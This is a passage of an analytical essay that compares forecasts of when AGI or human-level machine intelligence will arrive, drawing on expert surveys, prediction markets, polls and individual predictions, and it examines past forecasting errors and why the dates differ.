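These years assume that AGI arrives this century. Someone with the median expert's views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 50% chance by about 2057. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

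A footnote in the same report describes AGI as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a much harder standard than the 90th percentile, so any panelist who had the footnote's definition in mind was forecasting a later event.

Panelists were also forecasting one another's judgments. A panel can agree only after years of argument about whether a system qualifies, or never agree even though the system exists. Similar wording had already led to an error in LEAP's first report, which presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected it after a critic who writes as "titotal" objected. According to an update on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.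 The panel would produce almost the same number if every panelist expected the same moderate progress but thought a quarter of their colleagues would be impressed enough to call it rapid.

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, listed August 2028 as the forecast date for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. To count as weakly general AI, a single system must pass a kind of Turing test, two academic tests and an old video game. The first general AI system must pass a two-hour Turing test with expert interrogators, score well on knowledge and programming tests, and assemble a model car from its instructions. A system could meet all these requirements and still be worse at law than a good lawyer. Sarma and colleagues found early in 2026 that forecasts from prediction markets,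 and from models that project growth in computing power, also centred on the 2030s.

Researchers now expect a harder achievement at about the time an earlier group expected an easier one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median forecast of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. It defined such intelligence as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' latest date is 2042, but its definition requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than people.

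### One hundred and three researchers

The October 2026 Cybernews poll gives much earlier dates than AI Impacts or LEAP. Nearly half of its 103 respondents thought AGI already existed or would within two years, and Playtech reports that another 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected AGI between about 2029 and 2031. They disagreed more about superintelligence. About six thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% expected it in more than 25 years.

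Cybernews had too few respondents to give precise figures, even if it had drawn them at random. The 52.4% who think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough could represent anywhere from 43% to 62% of researchers. The 3.9% who think AGI is impossible are four people, who could represent about 1.5% to 10%. These ranges account only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that people with strong views were more likely to fill in an online form about AI risk. Respondents qualified by having published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints, which is a lower standard than a paper at one of AI Impacts' six venues.

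Hardly any published researcher claims that AI already greatly exceeds the best experts across a wide range of fields, so the six votes for existing superintelligence suggest that some respondents read the definitions loosely. The poll is decent evidence that researchers disagree widely, but poor evidence of how many hold each view. It can't show a trend because nobody had asked the same people before.

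### The shortest forecasts and the sceptics

Individuals give the earliest dates. Hassabis, who requires AGI to have every cognitive capability of the human mind, thinks it is two to three years away. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects "broadly superhuman" AI by about the end of 2027. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that he means systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field, including programming, filmmaking and politics. People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* quotes him telling the nonprofit Palisade Research that his timeline was "something like 1.3 years". He stressed that this was his own view and not Anthropic's.

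Lin's forecast covers much less than full automation. He expects people to move into other jobs at first, because companies would need to design better robots and then build billions of them before machines could replace physical labour at scale. He could be right about 2027 even if automating occupations takes decades longer, as the survey respondents expect.

Among the sceptics, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought agents still lacked too much, including the ability to keep learning from experience, and that each gap would take years of work. He said this before most of the results described here. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models are too unreliable to become AGI without quite different methods.

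In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a July conference keynote, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and people to adapt. His argument is about the effects of capable AI, so the arrival of a system that met Lin's definition would not refute it. He and Lin agree that work will not vanish overnight, but they disagree about whether people will eventually have anything left to do that a machine could not do better.

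Everyone here has some reason to prefer the answer they give. Hassabis runs a laboratory that competes for staff and computing power, and near-term AGI is a good argument for getting both. Lin's employer benefits in the same way, but Lin also wants AI companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace, and that request is more urgent if the date is only a year away. Marcus and Narayanan are well known for criticising inflated claims about AI, and either would find it awkward to say that those claims had come true. People also choose jobs that fit their beliefs, so a company that expects superintelligence soon will attract employees who expect it too, whether or not they are right.

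### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters' past accuracy is a better guide to whom to believe than their motives. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of results with what various groups had expected. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

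| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks completed 80% of the time | Most panelists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
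| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both sets of test problems, but his forecasts were still too slow. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise on hard tests. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a model's score, so an equivalent later gain would take it from 10% to, say, 20% rather than 12%.

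The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. If the Navier–Stokes proof stands, it came 28 years early. In the 2023 survey, the date for the same milestone was 2050, 27 years away, so researchers seem to have moved it later in a year when they moved HLMI earlier. The 2054 date also fits badly with their forecast that machines would be better than people at every task, including mathematics, from 2042, because it implies that machines would then take another 12 years to solve a famous problem. This is technically possible, since people haven't solved those problems either, but few respondents can have intended it.

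In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who expected rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%, partly because he thought solving problems with known answers might be much easier than having new insights.

One early success does not refute a forecast, because a median of 2054 leaves some chance for 2026, and events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14. The fact that so many forecasts missed in the same direction is stronger evidence, but the successes in Todd's table are closer to one big surprise than to five independent ones. The same models, trained in the same way, raised the scores in mathematics and programming, and the 80% task measure and much of the revenue also depend on programming.

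Todd's choice of measures also matters, because most of them are tests that a computer can mark. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now, but his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was too optimistic. Verdicts on the scenario *AI 2027* vary widely with the measure used. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. He notes that it predicted $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Naam compared the scenario with real research tasks and found it too optimistic by a factor of more than 100.

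### Forecasts that were too early

Predictions that machines would do everything have a much worse record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to AI Impacts' definition of HLMI. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the champion in 1997. The theorem came in 1996, when a program settled a sixty-year-old question in algebra, or in 2026 if the earlier result doesn't count as important.

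Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. By November 2026, after both deadlines, AI had solved problems that the smartest humans had failed to solve, but METR still found models worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Musk's forecast was therefore wrong if "smarter" means smarter in general.

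People remember failed bold predictions better than failed cautious ones, and nobody has collected a fair sample of old predictions. Still, there is a plausible reason why general forecasts would be too early and forecasts about particular tests too late. Once a test exists, companies can train their systems for it, so progress on it may be faster than forecast. General superiority depends on the slowest domain, which may be one that nobody knows how to train for. The recent underestimates are therefore good reason to expect AI to pass the next mathematical or programming test sooner than forecasters think, but weaker reason to move the date of HLMI earlier by the same amount.

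Todd suggests assuming that whatever the heads of AI companies promise in six months will take six to 18 months. Allowing Hassabis's forecast of two to three years to take up to three times as long gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035. But Todd derived the rule from short-term forecasts over a year and a half, and nobody has checked whether it works for forecasts several years ahead.

### Why the dates differ

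| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | 2026 | AI matches the best expert in almost every field | End of 2027 |
| Hassabis | 2026 | AI has every cognitive capability of the human mind | 2028 to 2029 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | About 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes four set tests | October 2032 |
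| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats strong professionals at nearly all desk work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

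The differences between these dates must come more from who was asked and how their answers were combined than from what they were dating, because the easiest achievements don't have the earliest dates. Lin's standard is among the hardest for desk work but has the earliest date. LEAP's AGI is easier than HLMI in most respects, since it excludes physical work and allows a machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks and to cost five times as much as a person. But LEAP's experts expect it eight years later than AI Impacts' respondents expect HLMI, even though they answered 16 months later and had more progress to look at.

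Definitions account for some arguments, especially about whether AGI already exists. Everyone in the Cybernews poll was given the same definition, including the 23 people who thought AGI already existed, but the phrase "a wide range of intellectual tasks" leaves room for judgement. Two people can agree that one system proved a famous conjecture and another failed at a short errand, and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

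Other people disagree about the evidence. Employees of AI companies have used models that outsiders have not, and they cite internal productivity that outsiders cannot check. Sceptics give more weight to work in which people judge the whole result, because models do worse there. Publishing more of the companies' records might resolve this disagreement, but agreeing on a definition would not.

The clearest disagreement about trends is on a question with a precise definition and public data. LEAP asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. When the survey opened, METR's highest measurement was 1.5 hours. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, which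 is roughly METR's long-run rate. If models then took until 2030 to reach eight hours, each further doubling would take more than two years.

The experts were thus forecasting a sharp slowdown. Ord's argument about the cost of training is one reason to expect it. But the Forecasting Research Institute notes that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Even if progress from there returned to METR's long-run rate, which is slower than the rate since 2024, models would pass eight hours in about February 2027.
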